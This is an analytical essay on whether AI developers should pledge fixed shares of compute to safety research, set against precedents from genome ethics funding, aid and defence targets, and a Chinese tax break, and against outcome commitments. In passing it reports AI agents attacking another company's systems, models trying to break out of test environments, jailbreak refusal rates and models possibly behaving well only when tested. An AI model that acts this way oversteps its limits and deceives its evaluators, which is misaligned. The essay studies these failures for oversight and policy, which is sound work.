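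In his essay, Amodei doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular amount of safety research in the time gained by slowing down. He wrote that developers "must make wise use of the time we gain" and that Anthropic intended to redouble its efforts on safety and alignment. The only one of his three steps that the company took on alone in September was a procedural one, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The second, limits on the speed of progress in democratic countries, would need agreement between companies and support from governments, and the third would need agreement with countries such as China. A developer could slow down exactly as he proposes, use the freed chips to serve customers, and leave its safety teams with the same resources as before.

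In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) objects that a year or two will not be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. If he is right, a budget share that achieves only as much as one extra year would also fall well short.

### Why a developer might refuse

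Since no company has publicly explained a refusal, its reasons have to come from what developers and their supporters have argued about related rules.

A developer might say that it already has every reason to spend enough on safety, because unsafe models are bad for business. OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 partly supports this, but the company moved its compute only after its models had attacked someone else's systems. Mowshowitz argues that the whole industry has invested so little in alignment that it is now losing money. If companies underinvest even when they lose money by it, self-interest is a poor guarantee against harms that fall mostly on other people.

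Safety needs also change faster than annual budgets. In the same month, OpenAI decided that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking and extended its monitoring to cover the model. Under a fixed share for safety research, those monitors would have competed for chips with experiments needed to meet the target. This objection works better against a rigid allocation than against a minimum. A company with a 20 percent minimum for safety research can still take chips for monitoring from the other 80 percent, and OpenAI had just paused some of its largest uses of chips.

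Another possible reason is that a compute share can make a serious safety programme look small, because, as Anthropic has cautioned, safety research needs relatively little compute. A company that believes this could instead pledge a share of its research money, which pays for both people and chips, and publish its compute figure as well.

In June 2026, Amodei made the more general argument that laws written when nobody knew what form AI's risks would take might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the most important dangers. A spending rule is less likely to miss those dangers, since lawmakers don't have to predict which risks will matter and researchers can change direction as they learn. But it is more prone to low-value compliance, because a company can fill its quota with work that does little for safety. Amodei's argument is also somewhat weaker now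 that he considers the risks clear enough to propose legislation.

Competition is probably the objection executives take most seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10 percent, because its staff and chips would go to rivals, and that the most careful developer would lose its influence if it dropped out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that slowing down lets foreign adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

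A safety share need not slow a company by much. If the chips are taken from serving customers, capability research keeps all of its chips, though the company loses revenue. If they are taken from capability research, raising safety to a third of research compute delays the company by about 1.8 months over an 18-month period in Gan's model. By Amodei's own test, that delay is acceptable if the company's lead is longer than two months. It would still matter to a company whose nearest rival is a few weeks behind, which is why a common rule would be easier to accept than a promise by one company.

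A common rule could conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. A deal to hold back part of their research might be illegal without the government's help, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" for this reason. But neither a share that a company sets for itself nor one that the law imposes is a private agreement between competitors. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it works on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

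Rivals can sometimes infer a company's plans from its compute figures. A drop in research compute, for example, can suggest that a large training run has ended. Developers could avoid this by showing the detailed records only to people they already trust with secrets. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and their tasks would include checking that a developer keeps its safety commitments. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could check internal records and publish only whether the company had met its safety share.

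## Fixed shares in other fields

No AI developer has kept a fixed safety share long enough for anyone to study its effects. Governments have promised or required fixed shares of spending since at least 1970, and auditors and economists have examined several of them closely.

### Ethics research in the Human Genome Project

The closest parallel is the Human Genome Project, the international effort between 1990 and 2003 to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its American leaders reserved part of their budget to study the harm their work might do, such as insurers or employers discriminating against people with genes that raise their risk of disease. James Watson, who ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the idea at a press conference in October 1988.

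The NIH first gave 3 percent of its genome budget to research on ethical, legal and social questions and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy, the other American agency in the genome project, had not planned to set aside a share. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that reserving money "will be a signal of whether you are really taken seriously", and the department then committed 3 percent. In 1993 Congress wrote the NIH share into law as "not less than 5 percent".

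The genome institute has kept to the rule, giving the programme between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of its budget for outside research in each year from 2018 to 2021. In fiscal 2023 the share came to $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The accounting is simple because the money goes to a separate grants programme, and the work it funds, such as a law professor's study of insurance, is easy to distinguish from DNA sequencing.

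Watson suggested in 1991 that the share could reach 10 percent by 1996, but three decades later it was still barely above the legal minimum. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly led the programme's advisory group in 1996, called it absurd to spend 95 percent on sequencing and 5 percent on its social consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

Critics complained more about what the money achieved. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, judged that the programme supported academic research well but had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. Nearly $900,000 of the first grants went to eight researchers who already specialised in genetics and ethics. She found only one grant, for $100,000, that directly concerned the project's effect on science. Yet a dispute over patenting genes and conflicts of interest among the project's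 own officials later contributed to Watson's resignation.

The advisory group also lacked independence. In 1996 its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at interference by the genome centre. The centre's director, Francis Collins, had vetoed a planned book on genetics and behaviour. Collins said that the group could express opinions but that its autonomy had limits. An outside review commissioned by Collins and a Department of Energy official recommended restructuring the group, and the remaining members resigned. The law protected the 5 percent throughout these disputes, but it did not protect the freedom of the people advising on how to use the money.

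Andrews also reported that Watson said he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". But people who worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the research. A leader could have set up much the same programme whether he wanted critics' advice or wanted to keep them busy.

Dolan and colleagues credit the research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, a Supreme Court decision against gene patents, and better consent forms for genetic studies. They work at a centre that the programme funds, and each of these results had other causes too. Still, they point out that almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology existed before the programme began. A steady share paid for a field of research that might not otherwise have existed. The Netherlands and Norway later reserved between 2 and 5 percent of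 some of their research programmes for similar work.

### Small firms and the US research budget

The genome share was easy to calculate, but a much larger American set-aside is harder because each participating agency works out its own total. Since 1982, federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research have had to give a minimum percentage of it to small businesses. The minimum was 2.5 percent from 1997 to 2011 and is now 3.2 percent. Eleven agencies take part, and they awarded $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025).

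The Small Business Administration (SBA) oversees the rule, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks compliance. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2013) compared what agencies had to spend in fiscal 2006 to 2011 with what they did spend. Eight of the eleven agencies missed the requirement in at least one year, but over the six years the eleven together spent $13.04 billion, only 0.6 percent less than the required $13.12 billion. Agencies often received their budgets months late and carried money over into the next year, so they looked less compliant when tested annually than over the full six years.

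Those totals depend on each agency's own calculation of its research budget, and some of the calculations were wrong. The Department of Transportation left out the Federal Aviation Administration's entire research budget, and when GAO asked for the legal basis, the department supplied none. By its own figures, it spent $36 million against a requirement of $43 million, a shortfall of 16 percent. Including the omitted budget would have raised the requirement by $34.7 million to about $78 million, more than twice what the department spent.

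Agencies also sometimes overstate their research spending. GAO's *Federal Research* describes a 1997 audit that found the National Science Foundation had wrongly included over $100 million of costs in its research total. At a required share of 2.5 percent, the agency would have had to give small firms about $2.5 million too much.

Decades of practice have not made compliance easy to verify. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017) found that eight of the nine agencies that submitted proper data for fiscal 2015 met the requirement. GAO couldn't judge the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Defense because they did not submit such data. Defense had accounted for nearly half of all the money in fiscal 2011. It eventually responded by asking Congress to change how its obligation was calculated.

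Oversight has also been slow. According to GAO, the SBA had still not published its fiscal 2023 report by February 2025. GAO published its own findings on 2006 to 2011 in September 2013, too late to redirect any of the money.

Legal authority for the programme also lapsed on 30 September 2025, and agencies stopped choosing new projects. Congress restored it in April 2026 and extended it to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A share set by law can therefore be interrupted if the law expires while legislators are still debating how to improve it.

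An agency can meet the requirement and get little for its money. Some members of Congress complain that certain firms depend on repeated awards and rarely turn their research into products. The rule also restricts who does the research more than what the research is about, so an agency can often comply by hiring a small firm for work it wanted anyway. That makes the rule easier to follow than a safety share that takes chips from an AI company's next model.

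### Britain's aid law

In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly called on rich countries to raise their development aid to at least 0.7 percent of gross national product by the middle of the decade. The countries promised only their "best efforts", with no penalty for failure, and the United States never accepted the figure. Most of the others have never reached it. In 2024 the major Western donors gave about 0.33 percent of their combined national income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7 percent.

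Britain reached 0.7 percent in 2013, and in 2015 Parliament tried to make the promise binding by passing an act that required ministers to meet the target every year. But if they missed it, they only had to explain why to Parliament, and the act listed economic and fiscal difficulties among the acceptable explanations. Under the act, missing the target also did not make anything the government did unlawful, so courts had little to enforce.

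Ministers used this provision about five years after the law took effect. In November 2020, after the pandemic had damaged the public finances, the government announced that it would spend 0.5 percent from 2021. The following July, Members of Parliament voted by 333 to 298 to keep the lower figure until the finances met two tests. Aid had already fallen in cash terms to about £14.5 billion in 2020 because national income had shrunk, and the lower percentage reduced it to £11.4 billion in 2021. In February 2025 another government announced a further cut, to 0.3 percent by 2027, to pay for more defence spending.

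The target affected how Britain spent its aid money even while the country was being generous. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found in 2015 that the aid department had hurriedly added some activities to its 2013 plans and delayed others to reach 0.7 percent of national income. Statisticians would not finish measuring that income until after the year had ended.

Donors also share a definition of aid, maintained by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that lets them count the cost of housing refugees in the donor country for their first year. In 2022 these costs took up about 29 percent of British aid. Britain reported, within the rules, aid of 0.51 percent of national income that year, but the rest of its aid came to only about 0.36 percent. The common definition made the figures comparable between countries, but they were still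 not a good measure of help to poor countries.

### NATO's 2 percent

The defence spending that displaced British aid also has a target. At a summit in Wales in 2014, members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed that those spending less than 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence would "aim to move towards" that level within ten years. Three members met it that year. NATO cannot fine a member or take it to court, but it publishes every member's figures under a common definition, so each government can see who is behind.

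Published spending figures and American complaints had a modest effect at first. Eight years after NATO's pledge, only seven members were spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. The number rose quickly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to meet the target. Fear of Russia probably did more to raise spending than the pledge did, although the pledge gave governments an agreed figure to aim for once they wanted to spend more.

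The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 2016 that Britain would have missed NATO's target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence if it had not begun to count items such as war pensions. NATO's definition allowed Britain to include these items, but counting them added no ships or soldiers.

The longest-running dispute is about whether the percentage measures anything useful. Greece spent more than 2 percent for years, but much of the money went to personnel and pensions. Denmark spent well below 2 percent, yet it sent troops to some of the heaviest fighting in Afghanistan and lost more of them per head of population than most of its allies. Defenders of the target reply that building forces takes years and requires money. The Wales agreement addressed part of the problem by adding a second target, that a fifth of defence spending should go to major equipment and related research.

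At The Hague in June 2025, members replaced the target with 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to areas such as infrastructure, cyber security and defence industry. Some Italian ministers suggested that a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count toward the 1.5 percent. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, argued that his country could supply the forces NATO had asked of it for 2.1 percent. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, was sure it would need 3.5 percent. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the detailed lists of forces each country has to provide are mostly secret.

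### Relabelling under a Chinese tax break

Companies can stretch a definition inside their accounts, while governments usually do so in public. The best evidence of how much companies do this comes from China, where the InnoCom programme cuts the corporate tax rate to 15 percent for firms that spend more than a set share of their sales on research. Since 2008 the normal tax rate has been 25 percent, and the threshold has been 6 percent of sales for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. A firm must also employ enough graduates and researchers, sell enough high-tech products and pass a special audit.

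A firm can save far more in tax by reaching the 3 percent threshold than it spends to get there. Suppose a large firm has sales of ¥1 billion and taxable profits of ¥100 million, and spends ¥29 million on research, or 2.9 percent of sales. Spending another ¥1 million on research would take it to 3 percent and save it about ¥10 million in tax. If it instead reclassified ¥1 million of office costs as research, it would save the same tax without doing any more research.

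In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for both responses in the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. They first counted how many firms reported each level of research spending and found jumps at 3, 4 and 6 percent. Firms of each size clustered only at the threshold for their own size. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster at 3 percent only after they lost those rates. The tax break therefore almost certainly caused the clustering.

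The economists estimated what firms near each threshold would have reported without the tax break by fitting a smooth curve to the firms well away from the threshold. In 2011, average reported research spending among firms near the threshold exceeded this estimate by about 25 percent for large firms, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones.

Some of the increase in reported research came from firms relabelling other expenses. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and travel. If firms relabelled those items as research, other administrative expenses should fall just where reported research reaches the threshold. They did fall there, by 0.8 percent of sales for large firms, which is about a quarter of the research those firms needed to report. There was no such pattern away from the thresholds.

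The drop could also mean that firms really had cut office costs to pay for research, or that different kinds of firms chose to take part. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides how much real research to do, how much to relabel and whether to apply for the tax break. They adjusted it until 30,000 simulated large firms behaved like the real ones. In the fitted model, relabelling made up an average of 24.2 percent of the research that participating firms reported, ranging from 4 percent near the low end of the distribution to 42 percent near the high end. The other estimates barely changed when they assumed that a quarter of the fall in administrative expenses was genuine.

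The 24.2 percent is relabelling's share of all reported research, not of the increase. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed 30 percent of the increase to relabelling. The 2021 estimates suggest a higher figure for firms that changed their reports to qualify. If a large firm reports exactly 3 percent of sales and 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, its real research is 2.27 percent of sales. The median participating firm raised its real research by 16.4 percent, so this firm would otherwise have spent about 1.95 percent. Its reported increase is then 1.05 percentage points, of which 0.73 points, or about 70 percent, is relabelling. This is only a rough guide because it combines an average with a median.

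The programme still increased real research, with nine out of ten participating firms raising theirs by at least 10 percent. Chen and colleagues estimated that doubling a firm's research raises its productivity by 9 percent. They also found that when relabelling is common, a threshold can work better than a tax credit open to every firm, because fewer firms apply and inspectors can concentrate on them. Small exaggerations were easy, but the expected cost of relabelling rose steeply as the relabelled fraction grew. Larger tax cuts made relabelling more attractive. In simulations with a 6 percent threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled fraction by almost ten percentage points.

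Firms could also have reached the percentage by falsifying their sales, but they did not appear to do so. China's tax office holds invoices from the firms' customers and suppliers, so a false sales figure is easier to catch than a travel expense recorded as research.

### Law, accounts and auditors

| Fixed share | Legal force | Accounting | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US genome ethics research, 5% | Law since 1993 | Separate grants programme | Congress and occasional reviews | Met, with little to spare |
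| US small-firm research, now 3.2% | Law, with an expiry date | Each agency calculates its own total | GAO, often years later | Nearly met by agencies' own figures, some of them wrong |
| UN aid target, 0.7% | None, apart from laws such as Britain's | Common OECD definition | OECD and national auditors | Most donors missed it; Britain met it from 2013 to 2020 |
| NATO defence target, 2% | None | Common NATO definition | NATO compiles members' figures | Mostly missed until the war in Ukraine |
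| Chinese tax break, 3 to 6% of sales | Condition of a lower tax rate | Research mixed with office costs | Special audit and tax inspectors | More real research and much relabelling |

Legal force alone explains little of this pattern. Britain abandoned its aid target within six years of making it law, while NATO's members eventually met their target without a law. The British aid law may have fared worse than the American genome law partly because British ministers could miss the target and explain why, whereas the genome institute would need Congress to change the statute. The genome share was also so small that few people had much to gain by fighting it.

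Clear accounts made more difference to whether the figures reflected actual spending. The genome institute could hardly relabel sequencing as ethics, but a Chinese manufacturer could easily relabel a manager's salary as research. An auditor helps only if the definition sets a rule it can enforce. GAO could show that the aviation budget belonged in the total because the law included it, but no auditor could object to counting refugee housing as aid when the definition allowed it.

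### What would carry over to an AI company

China's tax break is the only one of the five aimed at private companies, so its results apply best to AI developers. If an AI developer relabelled spending to the same extent as the participating Chinese firms, a reported safety share of one third would really be about a quarter. A developer that breaks a voluntary pledge loses no tax cut, though, so it has less reason either to relabel spending or to do additional research. A government that attached a large reward or fine to the share should expect more of both. Relabelling would probably also be easier at an AI company, because safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than research is from travel expenses.

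The American genome project gained a private rival in 1998, when the company Celera began competing to sequence the genome. The public project sped up its work in response and kept paying for ethics research. But Celera was not obliged to fund such research, and the ethicists did not need the sequencing machines. AI safety researchers want the same chips as the people building the next model, so a developer under pressure has more to gain by taking the safety researchers' share. The genome project is better evidence that a protected budget can build a new field of research than that it can withstand competition for scarce equipment.

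For AI developers, the small-firm rule is mainly a warning that the total used to calculate a fixed share can be understated. Federal agencies left large budgets out of that total and missed deadlines, even though they don't go out of business if a rival agency moves faster. A company would have stronger reasons to define its research budget narrowly.

Britain's experience is a bad sign for voluntary pledges by companies. The government cut the share when money ran short during the pandemic, even though its promise was in law and it faced a public debate and a vote in Parliament. A company's managers can usually change a pledge much more easily. Falling behind a rival would put similar pressure on them, and is likely to happen more often than a pandemic.

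Commercial rivalry gives AI developers a reason to spend less on safety, unlike the military threats that give NATO's members a reason to spend more on defence. NATO's practice of publishing comparable figures for every member each year could still carry over to AI. It would put some pressure on the developers that spend the smallest shares, particularly after an accident had made the danger obvious. NATO's first eight years with a spending target suggest that the pressure would be weak before then.

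All of these shares were also small compared with what the scientists asked of AI companies. None of the five precedents shows how an organisation behaves when it commits a third of its research budget to one purpose.

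## Spending pledges compared with outcome commitments

AI developers can pledge resources for safety, or they can make outcome commitments, which are promises about results or conduct. NATO's critics draw a similar distinction when they prefer to count the forces a country can send into battle rather than the money it spends on them. AI developers have made many more outcome commitments than spending pledges, and several of the outcome commitments came under serious pressure in 2026.

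### What a target does to work nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker spend more time on it and less on the others. In one of their examples, teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores have a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for the worker's time, the employer should reward the measured task less than if it were the only one, and should sometimes pay a flat wage.

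Suppose a safety team divides 100 hours a week between running experiments and interpreting the results. An auditor can measure the experiments in chip-hours but can't measure the interpretation. If progress is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task, an even split produces 50 units. If a chip-hour target pushes the team to spend 80 hours on experiments and 20 on interpretation, measured chip-hours rise by 60 percent but progress falls to 40 units.

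Outcome commitments can also draw effort away from whatever they don't measure. If a developer has to pass ten tests for dangerous abilities, its staff will concentrate on those and neglect any danger that nobody knows how to test for. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that an employer can restrict competing work instead of rewarding the work it wants. For an AI developer, that would mean limiting capability research.

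### When an input rule is better

Imagine that a developer could save $1 billion by skipping some safety work. Assessors later examine its models, and it pays a penalty if they find the risk above an agreed limit. They find against a careless developer with probability *h* and, by mistake, against a careful one with probability *f*. Doing the work pays only if

(*h* − *f*) × penalty > $1 billion

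Good assessors might catch nine careless developers in ten and wrongly accuse one careful developer in ten, so the penalty would have to exceed $1.25 billion to deter carelessness. If nobody has a good test for the danger, assessors might catch 55 percent of careless developers and wrongly accuse 45 percent of careful ones, and the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. A careful developer would then pay more than $4.5 billion on average.

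Delay makes this worse. If the result arrives so late that managers think they have only a one in five chance of suffering the penalty, the two figures rise to $6.25 billion and $50 billion. If the result is an irreversible catastrophe, there may be nobody left to collect a penalty, and regulators can't use the failure to correct the rule.

An auditor can check spending within months, without knowing how dangerous the models are. Some of the money does no good, but if companies waste half of it or spend it on other work relabelled as safety research, a spending rule still delivers half the benefit. A rule about results may deliver nothing if no realistic penalty is big enough to make companies obey. A spending rule is therefore better when results are hard to observe, arrive too late or can't be undone, provided that a fair part of the spending is useful. The worst risks from AI meet all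 three conditions. Assessing a model before its release avoids the delay, but the assessors then have to judge a forecast, which is even harder to check.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined this choice from the regulator's side. A regulator can prescribe the means, such as requiring every power station to fit the same filter, or set a performance standard, such as a limit on soot from the chimney. Prescribed means suit industries whose firms are similar, and performance standards suit industries whose results are easy to measure. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer saw most promise in requiring each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it. American food-safety rules for meat and seafood work this way.

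A fixed safety share sets how much of its research budget a company spends on safety and lets the company choose the methods. That makes sense when nobody knows which methods work, but it doesn't require the company to look for its own hazards. Developers' safety frameworks are closer to the plans that Coglianese and Lazer described. A company can write a good plan and ignore it, so someone still has to check what the company does.

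### What developers promise about results

Most outcome commitments use a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

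Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promises to keep its protections for such models at least as rigorous as they are now, but adds that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Because the result also depends on the attackers, even this promise is partly a commitment to effort rather than to a result.

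A *risk limit* would set a maximum probability of disaster. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1 percent a month. Anthropic rates risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the risk rose by half or tenfold.

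Developers can also promise a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to one. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. If a model did have this kind of misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other defences would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

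Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how it trained its current models, and tests of those models. No single argument supports more than "unlikely", and together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't share a flaw. One possible shared flaw is that models recognise tests and behave well during them, which would undermine both the tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument.

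### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, originally committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the promise to do this alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, about the change. Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and that a separate compliance framework had no binding terms on the use of models inside the company.

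Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as strict biological filters and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Those sacrifices were real, but the argument about staying at the frontier would excuse breaking any promise that threatened the company's lead, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing sets the developer back. Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would face strong rivals.

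In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model's release without having promised to do so. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Amodei, might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release costs revenue, but the company could still train a stronger model or use one internally. Rivals deciding whether to slow down can't rely on a voluntary delay that Amodei can end whenever he likes.

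### Anthropic's safety goals with dates

Anthropic published its roadmap at about the time it dropped its promise to pause. It wanted the roadmap's goals to be a "forcing function" that would make departments work together. Employees, the board and the trust that elects most of the board get a fuller version of the roadmap than the public does.

Anthropic had met two early goals by 2 April 2026. It had chosen and started two experimental security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It had said it would either set a follow-up goal within six weeks of finishing the report or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, within the six weeks, it announced that it wouldn't set one, because it already had a major project under way and thought other internal processes would keep it on schedule.

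On the same day, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the security projects from 15 May to 30 September. It said it was using the resources for a broader set of security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated computer networks, one of the ideas under study, would be practical within a year or two. Anthropic has said it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had weakened a goal for that reason or because its priorities had changed.

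Another goal was to build an automated system at least as good at getting past Anthropic's chemical and biological filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was a measurable result, and Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of achieving it.

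The roadmap has a better record than the promise to pause, probably because its goals commit Anthropic to less. Anthropic chose the goals and decides whether it has met them, and missing one doesn't require it to stop training or withdraw a model.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

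OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, while many other jobs waited. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

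OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. In the same announcement, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. It would initially give only a small group of testers access to the strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

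The threshold seems to have affected OpenAI's work far more quickly than the company's 2023 compute pledge did. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before, and the company cited both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Its September account described the two-week pause as following the attack. It is therefore unclear how much work OpenAI would have stopped because of the threshold alone.

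OpenAI also ran the evaluations, interpreted them and decided when it was safe to continue. Its framework sets no numerical threshold for whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up these refusals, but an outsider can't tell from the framework's wording whether 91.5 percent is sufficient.

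In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. With its normal safeguards off, Sol tried in 56 percent of cases and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a behaviour that had caused harm, but OpenAI had most reason to train against that behaviour, so the improvement is weaker evidence about dangers that haven't yet appeared.

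### METR's verdict on the evidence

METR has tested outcome commitments by asking whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report for METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

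That last doubt is the most serious for a risk limit. If an assessment would give much the same result whether the risk was high or low, *h* and *f* are almost equal, and no realistic penalty gives the developer a reason to be careful. The agreement that risk was low rests on the models' limited ability, which developers are working to increase, so it gives little reassurance about later models.

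The team worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing and changed none of the conclusions, so its veto power didn't prevent criticism in this case.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised an earlier report for relying on a survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By August Anthropic had revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers should correct bad thresholds, but if a developer can change a threshold whenever its models get close, they may never cross it.

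Safeguards can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. The Next Web reported Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to help train models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, which reduced the danger. An audit of safety spending would probably have missed the gap, because Anthropic had paid for the filters and was running them elsewhere.

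### Six points of comparison

| | Spending pledge | Outcome commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Exact fraction, disputed definition of safety research | Vague terms such as "many" systems and "sufficiently" low risk |
| Visibility | Auditors could check it from internal records | Outsiders can see a delayed release but little of the evidence |
| Ease of gaming | Relabelling, narrow totals, postponement | Easy tests, revised thresholds, models that recognise tests |
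| Cost of breaking | Mostly reputation and staff | The same, plus small fines in California and lawsuits after an accident |
| Fit to the goal | Indirect | Direct, if assessors can measure the risk |
| Under competition | Small regular cost, easy to put off | Large cost, often when a rival is close |

A regulator could make a spending pledge clear by ruling on what counts as safety spending, for instance by excluding misuse filters. Even people who thought the ruling foolish could then calculate the same figure. No ruling can give people an agreed way to calculate the probability that a model will escape human control. A regulator could specify which tests a developer must run, but the developer would then be promising to pass those tests rather than to keep the probability low.

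Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as METR quoted it. This fear is reasonable, since publishing the evidence could speed up the race. Disclosing the share of research spending that goes to safety reveals less, because rivals can learn little from a single percentage about how to build a better model.

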